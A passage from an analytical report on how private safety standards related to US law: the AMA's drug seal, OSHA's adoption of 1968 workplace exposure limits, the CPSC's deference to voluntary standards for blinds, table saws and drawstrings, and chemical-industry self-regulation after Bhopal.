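- a description of how the manufacturer made it and controlled its quality
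- samples, if required, and the proposed label

The Secretary could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe, if the manufacturing controls were too weak, or if there was too little information to decide. If the Secretary did nothing, the application took effect after 60 days, even without a finding that the drug was safe. The Secretary could extend this period to 180 days.

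Several of these demands resemble the Council's rules, especially disclosure of composition. But Cavers says the ideas in the original bill came primarily from FDA officials, and an AMA witness told Congress in 1934 that the AMA had not written it. The new-drug section was added later, in response to the elixir. It is hard to show that any particular requirement in the 1938 Act came from the Council.

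### The end of the seal and proof of efficacy

The 1938 Act did not require manufacturers to show that a drug worked. Congress made an exception for penicillin in 1945, and later for other antibiotics, by requiring the FDA to certify their effectiveness. For most other drugs, the Council was still the main body reviewing effectiveness, and manufacturers could ignore it. Time's *Medicine* reported that manufacturers were selling antihistamines "by the carload" as a cure for the common cold while the Council announced that it was not convinced by the evidence.

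The AMA dropped the seal in 1955. Senator Estes Kefauver, who led an investigation of the drug industry, accused it of doing so to sell more advertising. The AMA gave a different account. Wardell and Lasagna think the reasons probably included a huge increase in work, staff changes, a loss of militancy and the cost of the programme. Advertising income rose after the seal ended, but it had already been rising.

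The AMA had a conflict of interest throughout, so that timing does not clear it. The Council's main sanction was to turn away advertisers, so enforcing its rules cost the AMA money. Its rules also steered promotion towards doctors, many of whom read the AMA's journals. According to *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, drug advertising covered a growing share of the AMA's operating expenses after 1924. A sister committee on foods required makers of infant formula to advertise only to the medical profession, and formula became one of the most advertised products in the AMA's journal. By 1963 the AMA was earning $10.1 million a year from advertisements in its scientific journals.

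Kefauver's hearings had drawn attention to weak evidence for drugs' effectiveness, but Wardell and Lasagna think the legislation would almost certainly have failed without thalidomide. This sleeping pill caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market. Wardell and Lasagna note that the new requirements would not have prevented such a tragedy, because thalidomide's problem was its toxicity.

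The 1962 amendments required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a drug was effective before selling it. They also applied to drugs already on the market. In 1966 the FDA commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to review 4,000 drugs that it had approved since 1938 on safety alone.

| | AMA's Council | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it bound | Manufacturers that wanted a listing or AMA advertising | Anyone selling a new drug across state lines | The same, plus manufacturers of drugs approved earlier |
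| Safety | Part of the review | Evidence required before sale | Stricter controls, including on trials |
| Efficacy | Promise of therapeutic value in the 1919 rules | No general requirement | Proof required before sale |
| Effect of refusal | No AMA advertising, and often a critical report | No legal sale across state lines | No legal sale across state lines |

### Did the seal prepare the law or delay it?

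The evidence that the Council prepared the way for federal law is stronger for 1962 than for 1938. Wardell and Lasagna write that the federal government "essentially adopted" the Council's programme in 1962 in a more comprehensive form, after the AMA had helped to improve the methods of evaluating drugs. They were sceptical of the 1962 law and wrote for a think tank that favours free markets, so they may have been inclined to credit a private scheme. But the Council clearly did work on methods, as its report by Van Winkle, Herwick and colleagues, *Laboratory and clinical appraisal on new drugs* (1944), appeared eighteen years before the 1962 law. Federal chemists had also sat on the Council from the beginning, though expertise could therefore have passed from the government to the Council as well.

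Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* gives more of the credit to the FDA. In its account, the agency worked with university professors and company researchers after 1938 to build a new system for evaluating drugs, in which large controlled studies replaced doctors' testimonials. The Council had distrusted testimonials decades earlier, but its standard, a promise of therapeutic value, was much weaker than what a controlled study can show. Cavers's doubts about licensing also suggest that thirty years of Council reviews had not convinced everyone that the government could do the same for every drug.

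There is less evidence that the Council delayed the law. The AMA campaigned vigorously for the 1906 Act, so it was not trying to forestall regulation when it founded the Council. In the 1930s, according to Cavers, opponents said that the new bill would make the Secretary of Agriculture a "czar", end self-medication and discard settled case law. None of these arguments relied on the Council as a substitute for regulation. The strongest opposition came from makers of patent medicines and from apple growers, who objected to limits on pesticide residues. Most newspapers barely covered the bill, largely because they feared losing advertising revenue, according to Cavers.

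The best evidence for delay is the AMA's behaviour in those years. It sent no witness to the 1933 hearings, only a brief complaining about the Secretary's rule-making powers, and Cavers calls its support in 1934 tepid. The Council may have made doctors feel less need for a law, or the AMA may not have wanted to upset its advertisers, but neither motive is documented. In 1938, however, the AMA's journal attacked an amendment that would have made it easier for courts to block the FDA's rules.

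Disasters explain the timing of both laws better than the Council does. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars widely accept that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. According to the FDA's history, the 1938 bill stalled for five years until the elixir deaths reshaped its drug provisions and pushed it through Congress. Congress passed the law on efficacy only after thalidomide, seven years after the AMA dropped the seal in 1955. If the seal had been holding back that law, one might have expected Congress to act sooner.

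## Workplace chemical limits that became law in 1971 and stayed there

The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 set their own requirements for manufacturers, even where the AMA's Council had made similar demands first. In 1970 Congress took a faster route with the chemicals people breathe at work by letting a new agency, OSHA, copy existing limits into law. Most of the limits OSHA enforces today come from a list that a private association drew up in 1968.

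### The private list

Despite its name, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association of specialists in controlling health hazards at work. Since 1946 an ACGIH committee has issued a list of threshold limit values (TLVs), which are usually concentrations in air averaged over an eight-hour shift. ACGIH believes nearly all workers could breathe a substance at its TLV day after day without harm.

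The committee revises the list every year. In the 1960s it began announcing planned changes in advance and asking companies for data. A companion volume gives the evidence for each value from animal experiments, tests on volunteers and "industrial experience", meaning reports on workers who handle the substance. *But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) reports that the committee gave human evidence the most weight.

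Companies held most of the evidence on how chemicals affected people. Castleman and Ziem (1988) explain in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* that no federal rules covered hazards in general industry before 1971, and that state agencies had few staff and little power. University researchers depended on industry for funding and for their students' jobs. The committee's chairman, government toxicologist Herbert Stokinger, kept asking companies for data and in 1969 called the chemical industry's contribution on new substances pathetic. The committee acknowledged from the start that it weighed workers' health against the cost to industry.

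### Easy to adopt, hard to change

The TLVs became law in two steps. The Department of Labor first adopted the 1968 list for companies with government contracts, which made the values "established federal standards". Section 6(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 then gave OSHA two years to adopt any such standard, or any national consensus standard, without public comment or a hearing. In 1971 OSHA adopted about 400 limits from the 1968 list and about 25 from the American Standards Association, another private body, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014). This extended the limits for government contractors to almost every private employer. ACGIH says it does not intend TLVs as legal standards.

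Congress expected OSHA to keep improving the limits as knowledge advanced. But after the two years, nearly every change had to go through section 6(b) of the Act, which is far more demanding.

| | Adopting a limit under section 6(a) | Changing it under section 6(b) |
|---|---|---|
| When OSHA can do it | First two years only | Any time |
| Public involvement | None required | Notice, comments and a hearing on request |
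| What OSHA must show | Nothing about risk or cost | A significant risk at the existing limit, and a new limit that industry can meet and afford |
| Output by 1988 | About 425 limits | 24 standards for particular substances |

The requirement to show a significant risk comes from a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene. OSHA had cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm because benzene causes leukaemia and nobody had found a safe level. The Court threw out the new limit because OSHA had not shown a significant risk at 10 ppm. It suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could count as significant, and OSHA has since generally applied that figure to a 45-year working life.

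The new limit must also be feasible. OSHA has to show that a typical firm could meet it in most of its operations, and that the cost would not threaten the industry's existence. Courts then check whether "substantial evidence" supports these findings, a stricter test than most federal agencies face. None of these requirements applied in 1971, so OSHA could adopt a poorly supported TLV without defending it. To replace that limit now, OSHA must prove that exposure at the old level is dangerous and that the new limit is achievable.

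ACGIH had no such obstacles and kept revising its list. By 1987 the list included 168 substances that OSHA did not regulate and 234 for which the TLV was stricter than the legal limit (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991, *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard*). Thomas Donahue of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, told a Senate committee in 1991 that setting standards case by case was "frustrating and painfully slow" (Multinational Monitor, 1992).

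### The 1989 update

In 1987 OSHA's director, John Pendergrass, began a project to update the limits all at once. OSHA argued that reviewing existing chemicals one by one would take decades and that it would never keep up with new ones. The agency used the latest TLVs to decide which substances to include. The final rule, issued in January 1989, covered 428 substances. It lowered the limits for 212, set limits for 164 that OSHA had not regulated before and left 52 unchanged. OSHA discussed more than 2,000 studies, surveyed 5,700 firms and estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

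About 90% of the final limits matched ACGIH's recommendations. OSHA said that the TLV list was the only readily available basis for such a large rule, but Robinson and colleagues disagree. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which Congress created to advise OSHA, had presented evidence that the limits for 98 of the substances were too weak. NIOSH had recommended numerical limits for 50 of these, and OSHA's limits for them were all higher, typically by a factor of 2.5 and in two cases by a factor of 1,000. Because ACGIH had not evaluated them, OSHA also left out 42 substances for which NIOSH had recommendations. Some of NIOSH's figures were out of date, and it did not ask OSHA to adopt them all, but they were a public alternative to the TLV list that OSHA mostly did not use.

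The update had wide support from industry and labour, but some companies and unions challenged it in court. Industry groups complained that OSHA had put too many substances into one rule and allowed too little time for comment. The AFL-CIO argued that the limits were systematically too weak and that the rule should have required employers to monitor exposure. The challengers disputed only 23 of the 428 limits, but the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down all 428 in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992).

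The court allowed OSHA to regulate many substances in one rule and to rely on ACGIH as an expert adviser, but OSHA still had to justify each limit separately. For most substances it had summarised some studies and declared the risk significant without estimating how likely workers were to become ill. It often set the limit well below the lowest level known to cause harm, a common precaution, but did not explain how it had chosen the margin. In other cases the new limit was too weak by OSHA's own standards. For vinyl bromide, which causes cancer, OSHA expected 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit, and said only that it lacked the time and resources for a more detailed analysis.

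The court also found that OSHA had assessed costs across groups of industries that were too broad. For example, OSHA compared the costs for dry cleaners, which use the solvent perchloroethylene, with the sales and profits of all "personal services", a category that also includes funeral homes, barbers and shoe repairers. It did not analyse industrial degreasing, the solvent's other major use.

The judges accepted that a single large rule might be the only practical way to update the limits, but held that Congress would have to amend the Act to allow it. OSHA stopped enforcing the new limits in March 1993. It revoked them that June in *Air Contaminants* (1993), and the 1971 limits came back into force.

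OSHA tried again in 1995 on a much smaller scale. Working with NIOSH, it picked 60 priority substances, narrowed them to 20 and studied seven in detail. After several years it decided not to regulate any of them. It found that exposure to some had already fallen and that companies had introduced controls voluntarily, while others would have needed an expensive analysis.

Industry opposition only partly explains why the limits stayed the same. At a meeting during this second attempt, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's way of doing it. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also called for an update in 2011.

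### The case of n-hexane

The solvent n-hexane damages the nerves. It first causes numbness in the hands and feet, and muscle weakness can follow. Symptoms may take months to appear, so a worker can keep breathing the vapour until the damage is permanent.

The legal limit is 500 ppm. OSHA adopted it in 1971, so the 1968 list presumably had the same figure. ACGIH later cut its value to 50 ppm, mainly because studies from 1967 and 1970 found nerve damage at levels as low as 210 ppm. So there was already published evidence against the limit when OSHA adopted it.

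In 1989 OSHA also chose 50 ppm, and NIOSH's *n-HEXANE* reproduces its reasons. Several studies had found nerve damage at 500 ppm and above, and others between 210 and 500 ppm. But OSHA did not estimate how many workers would develop nerve damage at the old limit, and it acknowledged that the relationship between dose and harm in humans was not well defined. NIOSH had used the same studies to recommend 100 ppm. The evidence showed clearly that 500 ppm was too high but not that 50 ppm was the right replacement, and the court's ruling required OSHA to justify the number it chose.

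The 50 ppm limit was struck down with the rest of the rule. OSHA's *HEXANE (N-HEXANE)*, updated in 2022, lists 50 ppm as the limit recommended by both ACGIH and NIOSH, and 500 ppm as the legal limit. An employer can therefore legally expose workers to ten times the limit that both bodies recommend.

### What companies told the committee

The newer TLVs also had weaknesses. Castleman and Ziem read the 1986 edition of ACGIH's companion volume and noted where it relied on unpublished communications from companies. They judged these communications important for 89 substances, and the communications were the only evidence for another 15. Together, these 104 substances made up more than a sixth of the list. Castleman and Ziem used their own judgement of importance and accepted that other experts would produce slightly different lists.

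Castleman and Ziem could find written copies of far less than half of this material. Stokinger told them that some of it had reached the committee only by telephone. The published summaries were often only a sentence or two. For zinc stearate, the evidence included a tyre company's statement that rubber workers had suffered no ill effects over many years, but the company later said that there had been no organised study. DuPont had tested another substance on six rats. The ACGIH volume reported that none had died, but left out that all six had developed shrunken testicles. Castleman and Ziem could not find out whether DuPont had told the committee about this effect.

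The committee also gave company employees responsibility for their own employers' products. Minutes from 1972 to 1976 show that it assigned major Dow and DuPont chemicals to representatives of those companies. Hervey Elkins, a state health official and longtime committee member, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits well above those their own plants used.

Roach and Rappaport compared the TLVs with the studies that the committee cited. In the studies behind the 1976 list, 17% of people exposed at or below the TLV suffered some adverse effect, and in those behind the 1986 list, 14% did. The TLVs tracked the exposure levels measured in those studies fairly closely, so Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits reflected what industry had thought it could achieve. The percentages are rough, because most of the groups had only about ten people and one group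 made up more than a third of the 1986 total. Only 4% of that group suffered ill effects, which lowered the 1986 figure.

ACGIH's defenders rejected the criticism. Roach and Rappaport quote Stokinger's reply that in more than 40 years there had been no serious health effects where exposures stayed within the TLVs. Ernest Mastromatteo, then the committee's chairman, said the values were based on health and on published scientific information. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm, since Stokinger meant serious effects, while Roach and Rappaport also counted sore eyes and throats. But Mastromatteo's reply is hard to reconcile with the 15 values that rested entirely on unpublished material. The next edition of the volume removed the citations to the company communications, a change that the follow-up article *ACGIH* (1994) called the most disappointing response to the criticism.

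The figure of 104 applies to the 1986 list, so it is better evidence about the limits OSHA tried to adopt in 1989 than about those it adopted in 1971. The representatives from Dow and DuPont joined the committee only from 1970, but companies had influenced some of the older values too. In 1948 the committee raised its limit for arsenic from 100 to 500 micrograms per cubic metre without explanation, the same year British researchers published strong evidence of cancer among arsenic workers. It later defended the higher limit with a confidential report from a smelting company's medical director. The 500-microgram limit became law in 1971, and OSHA cut it to 10 micrograms in 1978.

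### The limits in 2026

In October 2014 OSHA said that 95% of its limits had not changed since 1971 (Claims Journal, 2014). Little had changed by 2026, when OSHA's website described many of the limits as "outdated and inadequate" and listed new limits for only 16 substances under section 6(b) since 1970. OSHA publishes the legal limits next to those of ACGIH, NIOSH and California, and recommends that employers consider using the alternatives. According to *OSHA introduces voluntary workplace chemical exposure standards*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, OSHA admitted when it introduced these tables that one purpose was to encourage lower exposures without the slow process of changing the law.

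Many employers still rely on the legal limits. *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, describes a survey in which 85% of respondents used OSHA's limits. 35% used TLVs, and 24% used limits set by their own company, which were almost always stricter than OSHA's.

States can set stricter limits, but these can become outdated too. California set its limit of 25 ppm for the solvent trichloroethylene (TCE) in 1988, before scientists had confirmed that TCE causes cancer in humans. In November 2026 a state board proposed lowering it to 0.24 ppm, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026). The board calculated that a full career at 25 ppm would cause 106 cancers per 1,000 workers, compared with one per 1,000 at the proposed limit.

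OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits* still lists the federal limit for TCE as 100 ppm, which is more than 400 times the limit California now proposes. The federal limit comes from a 1967 American Standards Association standard, so ACGIH's values were not the only ones frozen. The 1989 rule would have halved it. While defending that rule in court, OSHA promised to reconsider TCE in its next round of updates, but that round produced no new limits.

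The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also regulates workplace chemicals. In July 2026 industry groups asked the EPA and OSHA to align their rules and remove duplicate standards, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Coalition Urges Single Federal Standard for Chemical Safety* (2026).

### Was copying the list better than having no limits?

Adopting existing limits in 1971 was almost certainly better than starting with none. Most workplaces had no federal limits, and OSHA gave them more than 400 within a year of the Act. At the rate OSHA later issued standards under section 6(b), producing 400 would have taken nearly three centuries. Starting with none would not have spared OSHA this slow process, because the Supreme Court's benzene ruling requires it to show a significant risk before it issues any permanent health standard.

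But the old limits also have drawbacks. An employer that meets one may believe its workers are safe. Castleman and Ziem report that manufacturers facing lawsuits readily argued that exposures below the TLV were considered safe, so a lenient limit can protect a company as well as its workers. Having a limit for every common chemical may also have made fixing section 6(b) seem less urgent to Congress, though there is no direct evidence of this.

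Congress could have made the 1971 limits expire after some years, forcing itself or OSHA to revisit them. It could also have tied the legal limits to ACGIH's latest recommendations, much as some AI statutes refer to evolving private practice. That would have cut the limit for n-hexane to 50 ppm decades ago. But it would also have let a private committee change the legal limits, including by loosening them. In 1982 ACGIH raised its value for trimethyl phosphite from 0.5 to 2 ppm after an unpublished Mobil report found no eye damage among 179 of the company's own workers exposed to the chemical.

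## Consumer products and the duty to defer to voluntary standards

OSHA copied private exposure limits into law in 1971, but since 1981 Congress has required the CPSC to leave a voluntary standard alone if it works well enough, and has allowed a binding rule only if it does not. No other American safety law in this history so explicitly puts voluntary standards in the place of regulation.

### The two-part test

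Under Congress's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), as amended, the CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing its own when two conditions hold:

1. Compliance with the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury.
2. Substantial compliance with it is likely.

If an industry has adopted a standard, the CPSC must find that one of these conditions is not met before issuing a rule. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that the rule's requirement is the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk of injury.

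Congress did not define "adequately" or "substantial". In its 2011 rule on drawstrings in children's clothing, the CPSC cited a 1981 House report that measured compliance by the number of complying products rather than complying firms. The CPSC has never named a percentage and decides case by case.

The Act also gives an industry a way to stop a rulemaking already under way. When the CPSC opens a rulemaking with an advance notice, it must invite plans to write or improve a voluntary standard. If the resulting standard meets both conditions, the CPSC must end the rulemaking. The standard counts from the day the private body gives it final approval, even if it takes effect much later. The CPSC cannot end a rulemaking or reject a petition on the basis of a standard that does not yet exist.

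An industry facing a rule therefore has good reason to write a standard, but only one just strict enough for the CPSC to accept. It has little reason to hurry, because a standard approved late in the process can still stop the rule. The arrangement works best when companies believe the CPSC will issue a rule if they don't write an adequate standard.

### Window-blind cords

A young child can strangle on a window blind cord within minutes, usually without making a noise. According to the CPSC (2022), its staff began working on the problem with the Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) in 1995. WCMA published the first voluntary standard in 1996. The standard required that pull cords not end in a fixed loop unless they had a release device, and that continuous loops, which work like a pulley, have a device to hold them taut against the wall.

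WCMA revised the standard several times, but often did less than the CPSC's staff wanted. In 2001 and 2002 the staff asked for stops on the cords inside the blind and for an end to free-hanging cords long enough to encircle a baby's neck. The 2002 revision required the stops but still allowed the long cords. Later versions dealt with Roman shades, warning labels and the durability of safety devices. In July 2014 the staff wrote again that pull cords and continuous loops were still the main hazards in the reports it received.

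Meanwhile, the CPSC counted about 11 reported window-cord deaths a year from 1996 to 2012 among children aged eight and under. Its *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) lists 100 deaths and 109 near misses from 2009 to 2021. Together, the figures suggest about 250 reported deaths between the first voluntary standard and the end of 2021.

In October 2014 the CPSC granted a petition from consumer and parents' groups for a mandatory rule, and published an advance notice three months later. WCMA then promised a much stronger standard, which appeared in 2018. It required stock (ready-made) blinds to have no operating cords, inaccessible cords, or cords no longer than eight inches. Sales of stock products rose afterwards, even though some prices doubled.

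Customers could still order custom blinds with long cords. In its comments on the later rule, WCMA (2022) defended the 2018 standard by arguing that stock products made up about 80% of the market. According to the CPSC's figures, custom products made up 44% of units sold. The Consumer Federation of America (2022) says that WCMA had promised to start work on a standard for custom cords by mid-2019 and missed the deadline. In August 2019 WCMA told the CPSC that it had paused its planned revision because of a new Canadian regulation. CPSC staff sent further letters in 2020 and 2021.

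On January 7, 2022, the CPSC proposed to hold custom blinds to the same requirements as stock ones. WCMA presented its own revision for custom blinds the same month. The timing strongly suggests that the threat of a rule prompted this revision after years of letters had failed to do so.

The CPSC still considered the revision inadequate. It allowed continuous cord loops with tension devices, which customers could leave unattached to the wall, and retractable cords that exposed up to 36 inches of cord when pulled. The CPSC voted unanimously to issue its final rule in November 2022. It estimated that the rule could cost a household as little as $24 each time it replaced all its custom blinds, about once every ten years. It also found that manufacturers were substantially complying with the existing voluntary standard. High compliance had made the hair-dryer standard effective, but it was not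 enough here because the standard still allowed dangerous cords.

WCMA sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rule in September 2023. Judge Pan (2023), in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, upheld the CPSC's finding that the voluntary standard was inadequate. The CPSC had not been obliged to assess WCMA's unfinished revision when it proposed the rule, either. But it had made three other mistakes:

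- It had not published the incident reports behind its estimate of injuries.
- It had estimated the cost of changing custom blinds from the prices of stock blinds, which are cheaper.
- It had given the industry 180 days to comply, relying on one manufacturer's comment against 401 objections and its own staff's advice to allow one or two years.

The duty to defer therefore did not defeat the rule in court. It also did not force the CPSC to wait until 2015 to start one, since its staff had long thought the voluntary standard too weak. But it did let the industry answer each round of criticism by revising the standard again, and the CPSC then had to assess each revision.

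After the ruling, WCMA called its voluntary standard a success that had significantly reduced incidents. Reported deaths fell from an average of 8.2 a year in 2009–2018 to 6 a year in 2019–2021, but the later reports were incomplete, and many older blinds were still hanging in homes. Of the 100 deaths since 2009, the CPSC found that 15 involved custom blinds and 20 involved stock blinds, but it could not classify the other 65.

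The outcome mixed private and public rules. A separate CPSC rule (2022) made the 2018 requirements for stock blinds enforceable. For custom blinds, WCMA's revised standard was due to take effect in June 2024. According to the Window Covering Safety Council's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revised Window Covering Safety Standard*, the revised standard eliminates free-hanging operating cords, a change the CPSC's staff first requested in 2001.

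### Table saws

In April 2003 Stephen Gass and others associated with SawStop, a saw manufacturer, petitioned the CPSC to require a system that protects people who touch a spinning blade. The CPSC published an advance notice in 2011, a proposed rule in 2017 and a revised proposal in 2023. The revised proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), limited the depth of cut to 3.5 millimetres when a probe, used in place of a finger, approached the blade at one metre per second.

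The voluntary standard, written by UL, relied on a better blade guard instead. It had required new saws to have a modular guard since 2010, but the CPSC found no fall in injuries through 2021. Old saws stay in use for a long time (the largest type lasts more than 20 years on average), which weakens this evidence against the guard. A study of injuries in 2017 suggested that saws with the new guards might be somewhat safer, but the guard clearly had not solved the problem.

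The CPSC estimated that its rule would prevent or reduce the severity of 49,176 medically treated injuries a year, with annual net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. The costs to manufacturers were also large. *CPSC seeks comments on its proposed safety standard addressing blade contact injuries* (2023), from the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, cites the CPSC's estimate of $100,000 to $700,000 to redesign each model.

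The people asking for the rule also stood to profit from it. In the dissent *Proposed Standard for Table Saws Would Create Harmful Monopoly*, Commissioner Feldman (2023) objected that the petitioner held more than 100 patents on the technology the rule would require, and that the CPSC did not know the status of most of them. By then, two of SawStop's patents had expired and a larger company had bought it. Feldman's objection would apply to any safety rule that only one company's product can easily meet, however strong the case for the rule.

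In September 2025 the CPSC (2025) withdrew the proposal and said it did not intend to issue a final rule. Any future attempt would have to begin with a new proposal. After 22 years of work, the petition had produced no binding requirement. The voluntary standard remained in place, though the CPSC never found it adequate.

### Toys, nursery products and dressers

Congress has bypassed the two-part test for some products. In 2007 companies recalled millions of imported toys, many because of lead paint. The following year the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act made ASTM International's voluntary toy standard mandatory. ASTM, a private standards body, continues to revise the standard.

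A section of the same Act covers cribs and other durable nursery products. It is named after Danny Keysar, a toddler who died in 1998 in a portable crib that its maker had already recalled. The U.S. Code's *Danny Keysar Child Product Safety Notification Act* requires the CPSC to issue rules that are substantially the same as the voluntary standards, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk. A voluntary standard therefore sets the minimum for a nursery product rule, whereas an adequate one prevents a rule under the 1981 test.

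Falling furniture is an important cause of injury to children, especially those under six, according to *Furniture and television tip-over injuries to children* (Lu, Badeti and colleagues, 2021). ASTM had a voluntary standard for dressers, but toddlers kept dying when dressers tipped over. IKEA recalled about 29 million chests and dressers in the US in 2016, and bereaved parents campaigned for a law. The CPSC finished its own rule in November 2022. In December, Congress passed the STURDY Act, which told the CPSC to adopt a private standard instead if it met certain criteria. The standard's tests had to simulate a child weighing up to 60 pounds and account for carpets, full drawers and several drawers open at once. ASTM strengthened its standard, and the CPSC adopted it in 2023.

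These laws also differ in what happens when the private body revises its standard:

| Arrangement | Status of the private standard | Effect of a later revision |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance under the 1981 test | Voluntary | The new version is voluntary too |
| Hazard list, as for hair dryers | Binding in a named edition | None until the CPSC amends its rule |
| Toys, 2008 | Binding by statute | Becomes binding after 180 days, unless the CPSC finds within 90 days that it does not improve safety |
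| Dressers, 2022 | Binding once the CPSC adopts it | Becomes binding only if the CPSC finds that it meets the Act's criteria and amends the rule |

The toy law largely avoids the problem that left OSHA with exposure limits from 1968, because an improved standard becomes law unless the CPSC objects. The CPSC can block a revision that weakens the standard, but an overstretched agency could miss a bad revision in the 90 days it has to object. Under the dresser law, if the CPSC does nothing, a bad revision stays out, but an old standard may remain in force after a better one is available.

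Both laws still depend on ASTM to write the improvements. If its committees cannot agree on one, automatic updating has nothing to update.

### The case for deferring

Defenders of the 1981 test can point out that the CPSC's own rules have often failed in court, as Cheit noted. The window-cord case shows that such rules can still be difficult. The CPSC took more than eight years after granting the petition to issue a rule, and then lost it in court. The court found basic arithmetic errors in the cost estimates, including a calculation that 54.4% of 134,867 shipments was zero.

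Voluntary standards can be much quicker. WCMA produced its first one about a year after talks with the CPSC began, and its 2018 standard removed dangerous cords from stock blinds without a court case. Industry engineers also know the products. In 2018 a WCMA task group that included CPSC staff developed tests for rigid covers that keep cords out of children's reach, and the CPSC used this work in its own proposal. But WCMA had not put the tests to a vote, so they did little to improve the voluntary standard at the time.

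The strongest evidence for deference comes from drawstrings on children's jackets. Drawstrings at the neck can catch on playground slides and strangle a child, and those at the waist can catch in bus doors. In 1994, at the CPSC's urging, several manufacturers and retailers agreed to remove or change the neck strings. In 1997, ASTM approved a voluntary standard that banned neck and hood drawstrings in sizes 2T to 12 and restricted those at the waist.

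| Reported deaths | 1985–1996 | 1999–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Neck and hood drawstrings | 12 | 2 |
| Waist and bottom drawstrings | 8 | 0 |

Adjusted for the length of the two periods, deaths from neck and hood drawstrings fell by about 75%. Three more children died between 2007 and 2010, and including those years reduces the decline to at most 58%. A Chinese review, *An analysis of children's clothing-related injuries cases reported by the media*, cites a separate American study that linked the standard to a 90.9% fall in deaths from all drawstrings. The numbers are small, but the decline is hard to dismiss, especially for the bus deaths, which stopped.

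The CPSC also estimated that about 99% of garments complied, based on 2.5 million recalled garments out of an assumed 275 million sold over five years. The CPSC counted every unrecalled garment as compliant, so the true share was probably lower. Compliance was also not entirely voluntary. In 2006 the CPSC warned companies that it considered neck drawstrings a defect and would seek penalties, and it took part in 115 recalls over the next five years.

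When the CPSC finally made the drawstring standard enforceable in 2011, it used the same power to list hazards that it had used for hair dryers, so the rule could not go further than ASTM's standard. The CPSC therefore had to reject a commenter's request to include trousers and sizes below 2T.

Drawstrings were also unusually easy to fix. Removing one costs almost nothing, and a shop can see whether a jacket has one. Custom blinds are harder to change and more profitable, and safer table saws need expensive technology that one company had patented. Deference seems to work well when the fix is cheap and visible, and much less well when companies would have to redesign or give up a valuable product.

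### Less pressure from the CPSC

The CPSC has become less likely to threaten new rules. On April 30, 2025, it voted 3–2 to propose a standard for lithium-ion batteries in electric bicycles and similar devices. Less than two weeks later, its only two remaining members, both Republicans, withdrew the proposal (Keller and Heckman, *CPSC Withdraws Lithium-Ion Battery Rulemaking*, 2025). Feldman, who had dissented on table saws, was by then acting chairman.

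In August 2025, CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* announced the end of several more long-pending proposals, including rules on table saws and off-highway vehicles. The statement said that rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict choice or reduce competition were no longer priorities. The CPSC still announced final safety standards for neck floats and water bead toys a day later, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*.

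None of this changed the two-part test, but companies may respond to it differently. WCMA made the two biggest improvements to its standard after the CPSC had begun a rulemaking. An industry that doubts the CPSC will finish a rule has less reason to strengthen its own standard, but the CPSC must still prove that standard inadequate before replacing it.

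## Self-regulation after disasters in the chemical and nuclear industries

Chemical and nuclear companies set up their own safety programmes after a disaster at one company hurt the whole industry's reputation, whereas window-covering makers responded mainly to the threat of a rule. American chemical makers responded to the 1984 Bhopal gas leak with Responsible Care, a programme whose members agreed to follow a set of codes and at first checked their own compliance. Nuclear utilities responded to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects the country's nuclear power plants.

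### The chemical industry's codes

The leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Another leak followed at the company's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Polls also showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. A company with a good record therefore could not restore its reputation alone.

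The chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified the programme in October 1989. The members, who produced most of the industry's output, had to take part to stay in the association. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

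Responsible Care had six codes, covering emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, and the handling of products after sale. Together they listed more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

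Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited the penalties competitors could agree to impose on one another.

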